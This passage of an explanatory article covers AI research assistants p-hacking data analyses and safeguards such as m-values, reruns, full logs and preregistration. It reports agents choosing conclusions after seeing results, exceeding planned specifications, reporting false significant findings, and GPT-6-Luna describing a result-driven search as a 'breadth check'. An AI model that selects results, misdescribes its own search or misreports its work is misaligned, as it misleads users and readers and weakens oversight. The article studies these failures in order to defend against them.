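The same finding had an m-value of 0.23, because about 12 percent of the analyses that agents tried were at least as negative. The result was therefore fairly typical, and an assistant that reported only the m-value would have missed that the agent chose it partly for its strength.

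Gunsilius and colleagues also tested the correction on 99 simulated datasets with no real effects. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding in 98 percent of them, and the correction reduced this to 5.1 percent, close to the intended 5 percent. They also used data from three published experiments, with the treatment shuffled or invented so that it could not have an effect. There, the correction reduced the rate of false findings from 97 to 5.9 percent.

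The correction also misses some real effects. When a simulated employment support programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79 percent of the time, while the corrected test found a significant result about half the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99 and 88 percent.

The method works only if the data consist of independent units, such as people or restaurants, and the agent chooses analyses in much the same way on small subsets as on the full data. The agent must also describe its analyses accurately, because an agent uses those descriptions to judge whether two runs chose the same one. Finally, the reruns must choose the original analysis often enough for the researchers to estimate a correction. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, none of the reruns chose it.

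The user must also write the prompt without being influenced by the results. The correction accounts for the agent's search, but not for a person who tries 50 prompts and publishes the best answer.

### Showing the results, prompts and logs

Bertran and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should show the results of many specifications and disclose the exact prompts, "on par with code and data". Readers need the prompts to see whether the user asked for a particular result.

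Running many specifications can also show whether a published method leaves out important details. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the study of football referees and let them make the choices it left out. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices made little difference. A wide spread would have shown that the team needed to describe its method more fully.

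An assistant should put this information at the start of its report. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations, agents often corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but only 7 to 25 percent of reports with a significant finding, depending on the model, gave the corrected p-value in the opening.

A complete log contains every prompt, specification and result, including failed runs. The software that runs the agent should write the log, so that the agent can't leave anything out. Few people will read such a log, but another AI can read it. Bertran and colleagues' auditor used full logs to check that the reported numbers matched what the code had produced.

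The explanations in a log are less reliable than the code and results. GPT-6-Luna described its search through the six measures as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the reruns showed that results influenced its choice. Some models also output only summaries of their reasoning, so even a complete log can leave out part of how an agent decided.

### Registering a plan before seeing the data

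An assistant can write its plan from the codebook, the document that describes a dataset's variables, before it opens the data. The plan should specify the main analysis and state what results would count as support for the hypothesis. Otherwise, the assistant can choose its conclusion after seeing the results, as Claude Code seems to have done when Alizadeh and colleagues told it to favour the hypothesis.

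Someone also has to compare the plan with the log. Claude Code's plans in that experiment implied about 20 specifications on average, but it ran about 53, and every run exceeded its plan. Human teams ran about 1.8 times as many specifications as they had planned.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration protects against selection only if the data don't exist yet. For studies that use language models, its title suggests registering the study for the next model, which nobody can run yet.

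The owner of an existing dataset could withhold half of it. The assistant would explore the other half, register one analysis, and then run that analysis on the withheld half. The test is valid even after a long search, but the search and the test each use only half the data, and the method doesn't work if the user can already download the whole dataset.

An assistant may also have been trained on a dataset's published results. In a test on data from a famous minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the study in 18.7 percent of its logs. The assistant should therefore state in its plan whether it recognises the data.

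*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for studies in which AI agents are the participants. Researchers using it record the exact model, settings and prompts, disclose any pilot runs, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. The same details would be useful when an agent runs the analysis.

### When a user wants a particular result

People can have good reasons to ask for a particular result. A scientist may want to know whether any reasonable analysis supports a theory, and a lawyer may need the strongest case for one side. An assistant can help both, as long as it doesn't present a selected result as a neutral finding.

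An AI research assistant should first answer a neutral version of the question. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the model misinterpreted the statistics in only one of 120 responses to neutral requests. Explicitly asking for complete honesty did no better, with four errors in 120 responses.

When the researchers told the model to look for positive signs in a study too small to settle the question, all 30 of its responses were wrong. Most presented the study as good evidence that there was no effect, even though the request favored finding one.

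The assistant can then provide the analysis the user asked for and say how it compares with the other analyses. For example, if a user wants evidence that immigration increases support for the welfare state, the assistant could give the strongest reasonable analysis and add that 71 percent of specifications gave estimates in the opposite direction.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did something similar when Gunsilius and colleagues asked it for the most statistically compelling finding in the minimum wage data. It chose a finding other than the one with the smallest p-value, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". But when they asked it for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, it reported a significant result 74 percent of the time.

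Users can reword an improper request until the assistant agrees to it, so refusals alone aren't enough. Rewording gains them much less if the assistant always reports how many specifications it tried and what they showed.

### What if the AI's own analyses are biased?

An m-value depends on which analyses the agents consider. Miao and colleagues found that repeating Agentic Bootstrap with Codex instead of Claude Code made little difference. The two agents agreed on 93 percent of decisions about whether a human result had an m-value below 0.05.

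Alizadeh and colleagues got less reassuring results when they compared both agents with 20 human teams on the same immigration question. The table shows how often each group linked immigration to significantly higher support for the welfare state. Doubling that share gives the approximate m-value of a result that is barely significant in that direction.

| Source of the analyses | Significant positive results | m-value of a barely significant positive result |
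|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 19.4% | 0.39 |
| Codex | 15.8% | 0.32 |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 0.08 |

The same result would look ordinary among the human teams' analyses and fairly unusual among Claude Code's. Using several AI models would help, but Bertran and colleagues warn that models may share blind spots from their training data. The assistant should therefore include human analyses where they exist.

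Someone could also manipulate the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could make an extreme anti-immigration result look typical. An independent group should therefore choose the models and prompts before anyone knows which result the comparison will test.

Assigned beliefs may also stop producing the variety that Agentic Bootstrap relies on. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none of the agents with an assigned view on immigration reported a significant result that matched that view.

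### Who would have to require these safeguards?

A propagandist can use an assistant that keeps no logs, or run 50 logged projects and submit only one. Good reporting by the assistant therefore mainly protects honest users from misleading themselves and their readers. It would constrain a propagandist only if journals, funders and data owners required it.

| Safeguard | What the assistant can do | What others would have to require |
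|---|---|---|
| Many specifications, prompts and logs | Include them with every report | Journals refuse papers without them, and repositories store them |
| Registered plan | Write it before opening the data | Data owners release the data only after registration |
| m-value | Calculate it for its own results | Journals require authors to share data so that others can check it |
| Reruns on resampled data | Save the prompt, model and settings | Journals require these details and decide who pays for the reruns |

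Anyone with the data can calculate an m-value without the author's help, which makes it especially useful against a propagandist. Rerunning the AI's analysis, by contrast, requires the original prompt and the same model, which the AI company may have withdrawn.

The m-value is also cheaper than reruns. The agents' analyses of the immigration question cost about $100, and researchers can compare any number of reported results with those analyses. At the same price of $1.68 per run, the 640 reruns for each simulated dataset would cost about $1,075, and the 3,000 reruns on the minimum wage data about $5,000. Journals couldn't afford to rerun every submission, because a propagandist can produce another analysis for $1.68. They could calculate m-values for questions that attract many papers and save reruns for results likely to affect policy.

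None of these requirements would reveal projects that a propagandist never submits. A data owner could count them by recording every analysis run on its own computers, but only if people can't download the data. An AI company could record how often its customers analyse a dataset, but it would have to monitor their private work, and a propagandist could switch to an openly available model.
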